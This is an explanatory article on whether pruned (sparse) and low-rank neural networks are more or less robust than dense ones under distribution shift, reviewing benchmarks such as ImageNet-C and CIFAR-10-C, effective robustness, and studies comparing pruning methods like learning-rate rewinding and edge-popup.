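# Sparse and low-rank neural networks under distribution shift: when they are more robust than dense ones, and why

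## What are sparse and low-rank networks, and how is robustness to distribution shift measured?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. In a sparse network, a set fraction of the weights is held at exactly zero. In a low-rank network, the weights are arranged in tables, called matrices, whose rows can all be made by scaling and adding a smaller set of rows. Engineers build both kinds mainly to save memory and computing time. Some experiments have found that these reduced networks also do better than full ones on data unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy photographs, while others have found that they do worse.

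### Weights, masks and sparsity

Most of a neural network's weights are entries in matrices. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by its weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix sets how strongly input j affects output i. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore has a matrix of 1,000,000 weights. A network is dense if every weight is present and trained.

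Pruning removes some of a network's weights. For each layer, a mask of the same shape as the weight matrix has a one for every weight kept and a zero for every weight removed, and the pruned layer uses the entry-by-entry product of the mask and the weights. The network that remains is called a subnetwork. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, so a layer with 1,000,000 weights keeps 100,000 of them at 90% sparsity.

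Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as a neuron (one row of the matrix), a filter in an image network, or an entire layer. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) pruned single weights, at sparsities from 50% to 95%. It mostly pruned globally, which lets one layer lose nearly all its weights while another keeps almost all of them, but for some methods it also forced every layer to the same sparsity. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) removed neurons and filters. *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) removed entire layers from language models. There is no reason to expect these kinds of pruning to have the same effect.

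### Rank

Reducing the rank of a matrix is a different operation. The singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input space, and each u is a direction in the output space. Each piece multiplies the input's component along v by the singular value σ and sends the result out along u. The singular values are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero, which is the number of independent directions on which the matrix can act.

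Keeping only the 50 largest pieces of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix gives the closest matrix of rank 50, measured by squared error. This rank-50 matrix can be stored as a 1,000 by 50 matrix times a 50 by 1,000 matrix, which takes 50,000 + 50,000 = 100,000 weights instead of 1,000,000. The saving shrinks as the rank grows and disappears at rank 500, where the two factors together have as many weights as the original.

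That is the same count as 90% sparsity, but the matrix is very different. The identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is 99.9% sparse and has full rank. A matrix filled with ones has rank one and no zeros. So a result about masks is, by itself, only weak evidence about low-rank networks.

"Sparse" has two other meanings that cause confusion. First, it can describe activations, the numbers that neurons output for a particular input. Barsbey and colleagues define the sparsity of a list z of d activations as 1 − ‖z‖₀/d, where ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. This quantity changes from one input to the next, and a dense network can have very sparse activations. Second, it can describe mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing component sends each piece of input to a few of many parallel blocks. Sharma and colleagues call one of their test models, the 120-billion-parameter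 GPT-OSS, "sparse" for this reason. It is dense by the definition above, because its idle blocks still hold trained weights that other inputs will use.

### Four kinds of shift

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as any difference between the training and test distributions. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution (OOD). This definition covers many situations, and research on sparse networks has concentrated on a few of them.

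The standard tests of robustness to **image corruption** come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. It takes less compute and is more common in pruning experiments. These corruptions are supposed to be used only for testing, not for training.

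**Spurious correlation.** Here some feature goes along with the label in training but not in use. Colored MNIST, from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, is an extreme case built from handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but the designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that reads only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, and in only 10% of the test images. A network with ordinary training reached 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far worse than guessing. The digit's shape is the invariant feature, since its relation to the label never changes. (Barsbey and colleagues use a different dataset of the same name, in which colour conflicts with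 the digit in 2.5% of training images, so scores on the two do not compare.)

Waterbirds is closer to a real photograph collection. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it by pasting cut-out pictures of birds onto backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their standard network was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is why papers on this benchmark report worst-group accuracy.

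PACS tests robustness to a new domain. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced the dataset, which shows the same kinds of object in four domains. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Researchers usually train on three domains, test on the fourth, and average the results over the four choices of test domain, as *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) does. Colored MNIST deliberately reverses the correlation between colour and label from training to test, but PACS has no deliberate reversal. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls the kind of shift in PACS diversity shift and separates it from correlation shift.

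For language models, the shift may be to a **new task**. This kind of shift is the hardest to define, because a pretrained model's training data are generally unknown and very mixed. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by further training a Llama 3.1 model on mathematics and treating MATH500, a mathematics test, as in-distribution. Their unfamiliar tasks included BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. These tasks are unfamiliar only relative to the extra training, and the original model may well have seen plenty of similar material.

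### Three meanings of "more robust"

Robustness most simply means higher accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. It can also mean a smaller drop in accuracy from clean to shifted data. These two measures can rank models differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops nearly three times as much.

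Real networks can also rank differently by performance under shift than by how much performance they lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network's errors on corrupted images relative to those of AlexNet, an early image network whose score is set at 100. The later ResNet-50 scored 76.7, where lower is better. When they first subtracted each network's error on clean images, to measure only the error that corruption added, the improvement disappeared and robustness seemed, if anything, to have declined. In *ControlledShifts* (2026), which studies trajectory prediction (forecasting where road users will move), the ranking of models by performance under shift is close to the reverse of their ranking by stability. A naive reference predictor performs much worse than every learned model there but degrades less, because it has less accuracy to lose.

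Effective robustness is an attempt to deal with this. Taori and colleagues start from the observation that, across many ordinary models, clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. They fit a line through those models, β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at any clean accuracy, and then measure how far a given model f lies above it:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy of f − β(clean accuracy of f)

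Suppose a dense network scores 95% on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones, lies on the line, and past models have gained one corrupted point for every clean point. Then β is just clean accuracy minus 20. Here are three invented sparse networks beside it:

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Expected corrupted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95 | 75 | 20 | 75 | 0 |
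| Sparse A | 94 | 76 | 18 | 74 | +2 |
| Sparse B | 96 | 76 | 20 | 76 | 0 |
| Sparse C | 90 | 72 | 18 | 70 | +2 |

Sparse A and Sparse B are equally accurate on corrupted images, and both beat the dense network by one point. B's gain is what its higher clean accuracy predicts. A is two points more accurate than its clean accuracy predicts, and this difference is its effective robustness. C also has two points of effective robustness, but it is less accurate than the dense network on both clean and corrupted images. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy from the original model to the modified one, which is +1 for A and −3 for C. They say a useful method should be positive on both measures. In practice, the two measures can disagree. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained against adversarial examples averaged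 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the original models.

In the table, effective robustness equals the reduction in the drop because the line has a slope of one, but real lines have other slopes. If past models had gained two points of corrupted accuracy for each point of clean accuracy, Sparse B would have an effective robustness of −1 despite having the same drop as the dense network. Researchers also fit the line after stretching the accuracy scale near its ends, so that a point gained at 95% counts for more than a point gained at 60%.

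Effective robustness assumes that accuracy on shifted data follows a linear trend with accuracy on the original data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test this in *Accuracy on the Line*. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, a straight line accounted for 99% of the variation between models (R² = 0.990), but for Gaussian noise it accounted for only 44%. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found much the same among pruned networks, where the trend broke down for pixelation, Gaussian noise and impulse noise. A couple of points of effective robustness are therefore fairly meaningful on fog, but on noise they may be mostly scatter around a bad fit.

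Relying on a spurious correlation, such as colour in Colored MNIST, raises training accuracy and sharply lowers test accuracy, so the two should move in opposite directions. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading OOD datasets and found that in most of them, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. They conclude that such datasets are poor tests of whether a model depends on spurious features. If so, when a pruned network does well on a popular OOD benchmark, there may have been no reliance on spurious features for pruning to remove.

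### Compared with which network?

Every entry in the table above compares a sparse network with its dense parent, the dense network it came from. This is the natural comparison for someone deciding whether to prune a trained network. It is much weaker evidence about why the sparse network did better, because pruning usually changes several things at once. The sparse network has fewer weights, and it has often trained for longer too. Lottery-ticket methods, for example, can train, prune and train again over many rounds.

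Comparing a sparse network with a dense one that has the same number of weights separates the effect of size from the effect of pruning. If Sparse A keeps one weight in ten, and a narrow dense network a tenth of the size also scores 94 and 76, then small networks are robust on this test and the mask doesn't explain Sparse A's robustness. Similarly, a comparison with a dense network trained for as long as Sparse A tests whether the extra training explains the result. The pruning procedure becomes the likely cause only if both dense networks do worse than Sparse A. Even then, something else in the training, such as the learning rate, might have made the network both robust and easy to prune. Dynamic sparse training keeps a network sparse throughout, so there is no original dense network to compare it with, and researchers who use it have to choose one and say how they trained it.

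A sparse network can look robust because the dense network it is compared with was not tuned. Research on generalising to new domains has had a similar problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reran specialised methods under common conditions on seven datasets such as PACS, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the earlier reported gains largely to inconsistent evaluation.

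When Miller and colleagues varied the size of their CIFAR-10 models, or stopped training earlier or later, the models stayed on the line (R² = 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set). They saw the same with fog. On shifts like those, being small or training for longer should not produce effective robustness, so a pruned network well above the line is interesting even without comparisons to equally small and equally long-trained dense networks. Gaussian noise has no such line, so those comparisons are needed there.

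## Why did early studies conclude that pruning makes networks more fragile?

Pruning can often remove most of a network's weights with almost no loss of test accuracy. Around 2020, two groups of researchers suspected that it also did some damage that test accuracy didn't measure. Both tested pruned and dense image classifiers on noisy, blurred and otherwise altered pictures, and found that the pruned ones did worse.

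### What a pruned network forgets

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, used gradual magnitude pruning. At intervals during training, this method sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, until the network reaches the chosen sparsity. The remaining weights can adapt as training continues. The researchers trained 30 networks at each sparsity and 30 dense ones, because two networks with different random starting weights disagree on many images even without pruning.

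Their main test used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Average accuracy fell from 76.68% for the dense networks to 72.60% at 90% sparsity. If pruning harmed all 1,000 classes equally, each class would lose about as much as the average. To check, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class. Then, for each class, they used a t-test to compare the results from the 30 pruned networks with those from the 30 dense ones. They counted a class as significantly changed if the p-value was 0.05 or less.

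They also compared predictions on individual images. For each image, they found the label that the 30 dense networks chose most often and the label that the 30 pruned networks chose most often. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so the change can be for better or worse.

| Networks | Accuracy (%) | Classes changed | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
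|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparse | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparse | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparse | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparse | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Unpruned, 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

With 1,000 tests at that threshold, about 50 classes should pass by chance. The 68 classes at 30% sparsity are therefore weak evidence of an effect, but the 637 at 90% are far more than chance would explain. Some of those classes gained relative to the average, though the losses were larger than the gains. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, 90% sparsity significantly changed two.

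The bottom row of the table gives a baseline for the PIE counts. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 is nearly harmless, yet it still produced 2,019 PIEs, probably because the vote on those images is so close that almost any change can flip it. Pruning up to 50% of the weights adds almost nothing to that number, while pruning 90% adds about 3,100 images.

PIEs are difficult even for dense networks, which correctly classified only 39.8% of the PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. The volunteers found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of PIEs and 9% of other images. They judged that 44% of PIEs required telling apart very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. But blur, overlaid text and similar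 defects were no more common among PIEs (13.7%) than among other images (14.4%). So the images most affected by pruning were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, and it isn't obvious that a network gets worse when it changes its answer on a mislabelled image.

### Corrupted images, after allowing for clean accuracy

The same paper tested pruned ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C. According to its appendix, the results are averages over five networks at each sparsity level. It reports each loss in accuracy as a percentage of the dense network's accuracy on the same corruption. At 90% sparsity, the largest loss was 40%. The main text lists this loss under shot noise, but the detailed results list it under impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%. The losses were less than 8% for brightness changes, JPEG compression and elastic distortion.

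These percentages make pruning look worse than it was. Under glass blur, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 36.9%, which counts as a loss of nearly 10%. In points, though, it is a loss of 4.0, slightly less than the 4.1 points that the same networks lost on clean images. Averaging the paper's figures for 12 corruptions gives a fairer picture:

| Test images | Dense (%) | 90% sparse (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
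| Clean | 76.7 | 72.6 | 4.1 |
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | 43.8 | 29.7 | 14.2 |
| Nine other corruptions | 52.9 | 47.8 | 5.1 |

Accuracy falls by an average of 7.3 points across all 12 corruptions. The drop in clean accuracy is a little over half that size, and most of the remaining loss comes from the noise corruptions.

The logit scale that researchers use for effective robustness gives a better comparison than percentage points. It converts each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), as in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). If pruning had lowered this value by the same amount on every corruption as it did on clean images, accuracy would have fallen by about 5 points both on the three kinds of noise and on the nine other corruptions. It did fall by about 5 points on the other nine, but it fell by 14 on noise.

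By this rough calculation, the 90% sparse networks were unusually fragile under noise and about as robust as their clean accuracy would predict on everything else. The calculation assumes that clean and corrupted accuracy fall one for one on the converted scale, which nobody checked for these networks. It is least reliable for noise, because clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under Gaussian noise even among ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Anyone using such a network on grainy pictures still loses the 14 points, but dense networks with the same clean accuracy might also vary a lot under noise.

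The paper's most dramatic figure, a relative loss of 60% on ImageNet-A at 90% sparsity, deserves little weight because the dense and pruned networks both got almost every image wrong. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its designers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The dense networks in this experiment were also ResNet-50s, and they scored 0.89%, or about 67 correct images. The pruned ones scored 0.36%, or about 27. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet are all near chance on ImageNet-A, and Miller and colleagues had to fit their trend line in separate pieces on either side of ResNet-50.

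### How much can be pruned before robustness suffers?

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, approached the problem from the other direction. They fixed the acceptable loss of accuracy and measured how many weights they could remove. Their procedure was a loop:

1. Train a dense network to completion.
2. Remove a set fraction of the remaining weights or filters.
3. Retrain what is left for as long as the original training, with the same schedule of learning rates (the sizes of the training steps).
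4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to reach higher sparsities.

The experiments used four criteria for choosing what to remove. Weight thresholding removes the weights with the smallest absolute value. SiPP scores each weight by its size times the activation it receives on sample images, so it can keep a small weight whose input tends to be large. Filter thresholding removes whole filters whose weights have a small total size. PFP also removes whole filters, but scores each by its largest effect on the next layer for sample images.

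The paper's main measure is prune potential. For a set of test images D, it is

P(D) = the highest sparsity at which error(pruned, D) − error(dense, D) ≤ 0.5 percentage points.

If a network has a prune potential of 85% on clean images and 20% on foggy ones, an engineer who checks only clean accuracy will prune far too much for driving in fog. The figures below are for weight thresholding, with corruptions at severity 3 of 5. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers added some corruptions to the training images and tested mostly on others.

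| Network | Clean images (%) | Average over corruptions (%) | Worst corruption (%) | Worst unseen test set after training on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0 | 72.6 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 82.3 | 4.6 | 87.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0 | 96.8 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 0 | – |
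| ResNet101, ImageNet | 81.6 | 76.8 | 0 | – |

For most networks, then, even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point under at least one corruption. For ResNet20, these corruptions were again Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Adding increasingly strong random noise to the images quickly reduced ResNet20's prune potential to zero, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. WRN16-8, a wider and shallower network, was unaffected.

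Lower clean accuracy can't explain these results, because a network at its clean prune potential has lost at most half a point on clean images. But prune potential uses a strict cutoff, so a network that is 0.6 points worse on one kind of noise at every sparsity scores zero, as does one that is 10 points worse. Repeating the ResNet20 analysis with tolerances from 0 to 5 points gave the same general pattern.

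Liebenwein and colleagues also measured the damage as "excess error", the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images. Comparing this drop between pruned and dense networks already accounts for any accuracy that pruning loses on clean images. Removing weights raised ResNet20's excess error by up to about 2 percentage points, and removing filters raised it by up to about 3. For WRN16-8 and ResNet101, they report little relation between sparsity and excess error. So the average damage across corruptions was modest, and much of the concern came from a few kinds of corruption.

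The pruned networks nevertheless behaved much like their parents. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers found the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the dense parent's predictions by repeatedly masking whichever pixel reduced its confidence least. The pruned networks could classify the images confidently from those pixels alone, but a second dense network trained separately could not. Under random noise, the pruned networks also predicted the same labels as their parent more often than the separate network did. These tests show that the pruned networks and their parent classify images in similar ways, but not that they are equally accurate on harder images.

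Based on these results, the researchers advised against any pruning if unexpected shifts may occur in use. They recommended pruning moderately if some of the shifts are known in advance, and fully only if training and pruning can account for all of them. They also recommended adding altered images to the retraining data. The advice against any pruning is cautious, given how little pruning harmed WRN16-8, but it is hard to know beforehand which networks will behave like it.

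### Does spare capacity handle unusual inputs?

Both groups proposed much the same explanation. Removing most of a network's weights barely changes accuracy on ordinary test images but does more harm on rare, difficult or corrupted ones. The weights that seem unnecessary may therefore help with unusual inputs, which are too scarce in ordinary test sets for the harm to show.

The evidence for this is indirect. PIEs are unusual images from the normal test set, and they were no more likely than other images to be corrupted. Separate tests measured the losses on PIEs and the losses under noise, and neither showed that the same weights were responsible for both.

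Liebenwein and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their CIFAR-10 experiments with nine corruptions mixed into both the original training and the retraining. The average prune potential of ResNet20 on the remaining test sets rose from about 67% to about 85%, and the worst case rose from zero to 73%. If a network with 15% of its weights can match a dense network that had the same training, it has enough weights to represent what it needs. The researchers accept this, and suggest that having many weights helps training settle on a solution that happens to be robust, an effect called implicit regularisation. They also suggest that varied training images can have the same effect.

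However, the experiment provides little evidence about truly unforeseen shifts, because the test included Gaussian noise, which is similar to the impulse and shot noise included in training. Training with corruptions also helped much less for filter pruning. With filter thresholding, the worst-case prune potential of VGG16 stayed at zero.

Later work suggests that capacity for unusual examples is not always good. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) gave some CIFAR-10 training images random labels. A dense VGG16 fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones. When pruned to its best sparsity, it fitted the wrong labels much less well, and its results on ordinary test images improved by 5.2% when 15% of the labels were random and by 34.6% when 60% were. Narrower dense networks behaved similarly.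 A large network therefore seems to spend capacity on odd training examples, as the explanation requires, but some of those examples are mistakes that it would do better to ignore. Jin and colleagues did not test on shifted data, so their result does not show whether the benefit of fitting unusual examples outweighs the harm of fitting mistakes there.

### What the pruning method leaves open

In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) compared three ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning continues from the final weights with a small, fixed learning rate. Weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training and trains again from there. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights but reuses the larger learning rates from earlier in training. On ordinary test data, both kinds of rewinding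 beat fine-tuning.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, blamed the early negative results partly on unsuitable pruning methods, because they found that some other methods, including learning-rate rewinding, can make networks more robust than their dense originals. This is a plausible objection to the ImageNet results, which rest on gradual magnitude pruning alone. But it doesn't refute *Lost in Pruning*, which effectively used learning-rate rewinding, since its pruning loop keeps the final weights and repeats the whole learning-rate schedule.

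For that study, Diffenderfer and colleagues point instead to the size of the starting network, which they think must have many spare weights. The robustness of WRN16-8 fits this explanation, but VGG16 fits it less well. Both networks could lose 98% of their weights without harm on clean images, but VGG16 could lose none under the worst corruption.

Too little training probably doesn't explain the fragility either. In the ImageNet experiments, dense and pruned networks trained for the same number of steps, and in *Lost in Pruning* the pruned networks trained for many times longer than the unpruned networks they came from. But neither set of experiments included a small dense network with as many weights as the pruned one had left, so the results can't show how much of the harm came from pruning and how much from being small.

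## Which pruning methods produce networks that beat the dense original on corrupted images?

To test their objections to the early studies, Diffenderfer and colleagues applied six pruning methods to the same image classifiers. Their CARD hypothesis (for compact, accurate and robust deep neural networks) is that if a network has enough spare weights, a suitable pruning method can produce a sparse version that matches or beats the dense one on both clean and corrupted images. Four of the six methods did so for at least some networks. The two most traditional methods, fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning, did not.

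### The six methods

All six methods remove individual weights, and in the main experiment they could remove a much larger share from some layers than from others. They differ in when they remove weights and in what they do with the remaining ones.

Fine-tuning trains a dense network for 160 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), removes all the unwanted weights at once, and trains the rest for 40 more epochs at the final, small learning rate. Gradual magnitude pruning, which Hooker and colleagues used on ImageNet, removes weights in many small steps during a single training run. If S is the target sparsity and p is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed, then

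sparsity so far = S × (1 − (1 − p)³).

Most of the pruning therefore happens early. With a target of 90%, the network is already about 79% sparse at the halfway point.

The two rewinding methods come from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. It says that a dense network contains sparse subnetworks, the "winning tickets", that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. Later work found that starting from weights early in training also works. Weight rewinding looks for a ticket as follows:

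1. Train the dense network for 160 epochs.
2. Remove the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Return the surviving weights and the learning rate to their values at about epoch 12.
4. Train to epoch 160 again, then repeat from step 2.

Each round keeps 80% of the weights, so ten rounds give about 89% sparsity and 13 rounds about 95%. Learning-rate rewinding is the same except that step 3 resets only the learning rate and the weights keep their current values. Renda and colleagues proposed this simplification and found that it matched or beat weight rewinding on ordinary test data in every setting they tried.

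Edge-popup and biprop learn which weights to keep but never train the weights themselves. Edge-popup freezes the random starting weights, gives each one a score, and trains the scores. The network uses only the weights that score highest. Biprop does much the same, but also reduces the surviving weights to binary values. Edge-popup's weights were binary here too, because they all had the same size within a layer and only their signs were random. When the researchers repeated edge-popup with ordinary random weights, some robustness gains remained, so binary weights can't be the whole explanation.

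These procedures take very different amounts of training. The table gives approximate amounts for a ResNet at 95% sparsity, calculated from the paper's settings.

| Method | Epochs in the whole procedure | Epochs spent training the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 160 | 160 |
| Fine-tuning | 200 | 200 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 160 | 160 |
| Weight rewinding | 2,080 | 160 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 2,080 | 2,080 |
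| Edge-popup and biprop | 250 | 0 |

### Which networks gained

The main experiment used five VGG and ResNet architectures. It compared 750 networks, pruned to five sparsities from 50% to 95%, with 25 dense ones, using five runs of every combination. All were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C. Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning reduced robustness, especially at high sparsity. The rewinding methods gave moderate gains in both clean and corrupted accuracy. Edge-popup and biprop gave the largest gains in corrupted accuracy, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy.

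The paper shows those results only as graphs, but its appendix has exact figures from a second set of experiments, averaged over three runs. Each cell below gives clean / corrupted accuracy, in per cent, for ResNet-18 networks trained without any special images. The dense network scored 95.1 / 73.7.

| Method | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.6 / 73.6 | 94.1 / 71.5 | 93.4 / 68.0 |
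| Gradual magnitude pruning | 94.3 / 73.0 | 94.0 / 72.9 | 93.9 / 73.0 |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 / 74.4 | 95.2 / 74.3 | 95.1 / 74.3 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 / 75.7 | 95.6 / 76.1 | 95.7 / 75.6 |
| Edge-popup | 94.4 / 74.4 | 94.1 / 76.0 | 92.7 / 73.4 |
| Biprop | 94.1 / 74.3 | 93.6 / 74.6 | 92.1 / 73.4 |

Learning-rate rewinding clearly performs best here, and edge-popup comes close only at 90% sparsity. Gradual magnitude pruning loses less than a point of robustness, far less than in the ImageNet experiments. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the networks pruned with learning-rate rewinding used the standard ResNet-18 design, while all the others, including the dense ones, used a modified version.

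The random-weight methods work better on larger networks. The next table shows how many points of accuracy on corrupted images each method gained or lost at 95% sparsity. The network sizes come from the memory figures in the paper.

| Dense network | Weights (millions) | Dense accuracy (%) | Weight rewinding | Learning-rate rewinding | Edge-popup | Biprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 5 | 71.2 | −0.1 | +0.9 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
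| ResNet-18 | 11 | 73.7 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 74.4 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-18 | 45 | 74.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

This fits the part of the hypothesis about spare weights, because a larger starting network offers more choices when training can only choose which random weights to keep. The largest gain in the tables for these four networks came from a version of edge-popup that prunes every layer equally. On WideResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, it raised corrupted accuracy by 3.6 points, to 78.2%, and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

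A similar hint comes from *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization* (2023), which removed whole layers instead of single weights. One subnetwork of ResNet-56 gained 3.73 points on corrupted CIFAR images and 1.75 on CIFAR-10.2. The shallower ResNet-32 did less well, and one of its subnetworks lost 0.05 and 1.15 points on the same tests.

These networks' robustness doesn't seem to come from their small size. At 95% sparsity, WideResNet-18 keeps about 2.2 million weights, fewer than half as many as the dense ResNeXt-29. Yet with learning-rate rewinding it scored 77.1% on corrupted images, compared with 71.2% for ResNeXt-29. The two designs differ in other ways, so this is only a rough control. *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?* (Chen et al., 2022) also recommends a good sparse subnetwork of a large model over a small dense model with a similar number of weights.

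### Does the gain go beyond clean accuracy?

Learning-rate rewinding also improved clean accuracy, by 0.2 to 0.8 points across these four networks. These gains are smaller than the two-point gain on corrupted images, but at 95% accuracy, an improvement of half a point removes a tenth of all errors.

If corrupted accuracy rose by the same amount as clean accuracy on the logit scale, WideResNet-18 at 95% sparsity would score 77.2% on corrupted images. The pruned networks scored 77.1%. For ResNeXt-29, the predicted and actual scores are both 72.1%. ResNet-18 scored 75.6% against a predicted 76.3%, and ResNet-50 scored 75.7% against a predicted 77.4%. So learning-rate rewinding may have made these networks better at classifying images in general, with no special benefit for corrupted ones.

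Edge-popup, by contrast, produced a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity whose clean accuracy was a point below the dense network's but whose corrupted accuracy was 2.3 points above. If corrupted accuracy rises with clean accuracy, the sparse network should have scored lower on both, so its gain counts as effective robustness whatever the exact slope of the trend. Diffenderfer and colleagues also saw effective robustness from edge-popup and biprop in some VGG-type networks, and left the reason as an open question.

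These comparisons need some caution because clean accuracy only loosely predicts corrupted accuracy in this experiment. The four dense networks all scored between 95.1% and 95.4% on clean images, but ranged from 71.2% to 74.6% on corrupted ones. That 3.4-point spread is larger than any gain from learning-rate rewinding.

### Did the dense networks train for long enough?

The dense ResNets trained for 160 epochs, while the networks pruned with learning-rate rewinding trained for about 13 times as long (2,080 epochs). The paper has no dense network trained for that long, so its main comparison can't separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of extra training.

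In an appendix, the researchers turned fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one change at a time, using ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity. Fine-tuning for longer gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Resetting the learning rate as well raised this to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. They concluded that repeated pruning matters most, and that 13 rounds may be more than necessary. However, each round of pruning adds another round of training, so this experiment also doesn't separate the effect of repeated pruning from that of extra training.

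Weight rewinding partly controls for the effect of extra training. Each round resets the remaining weights to their values at epoch 12, so the final weights have had only 160 epochs of training, and the earlier rounds affect only which weights survive. Its networks still beat the dense ones by 0.6 points on ResNet-18 and 1.6 on WideResNet-18, though not on ResNeXt-29, so a good mask seems to help a little. Learning-rate rewinding added another 1.3 points on ResNet-18 and 0.9 on WideResNet-18, but its extra training could well account for those gains.

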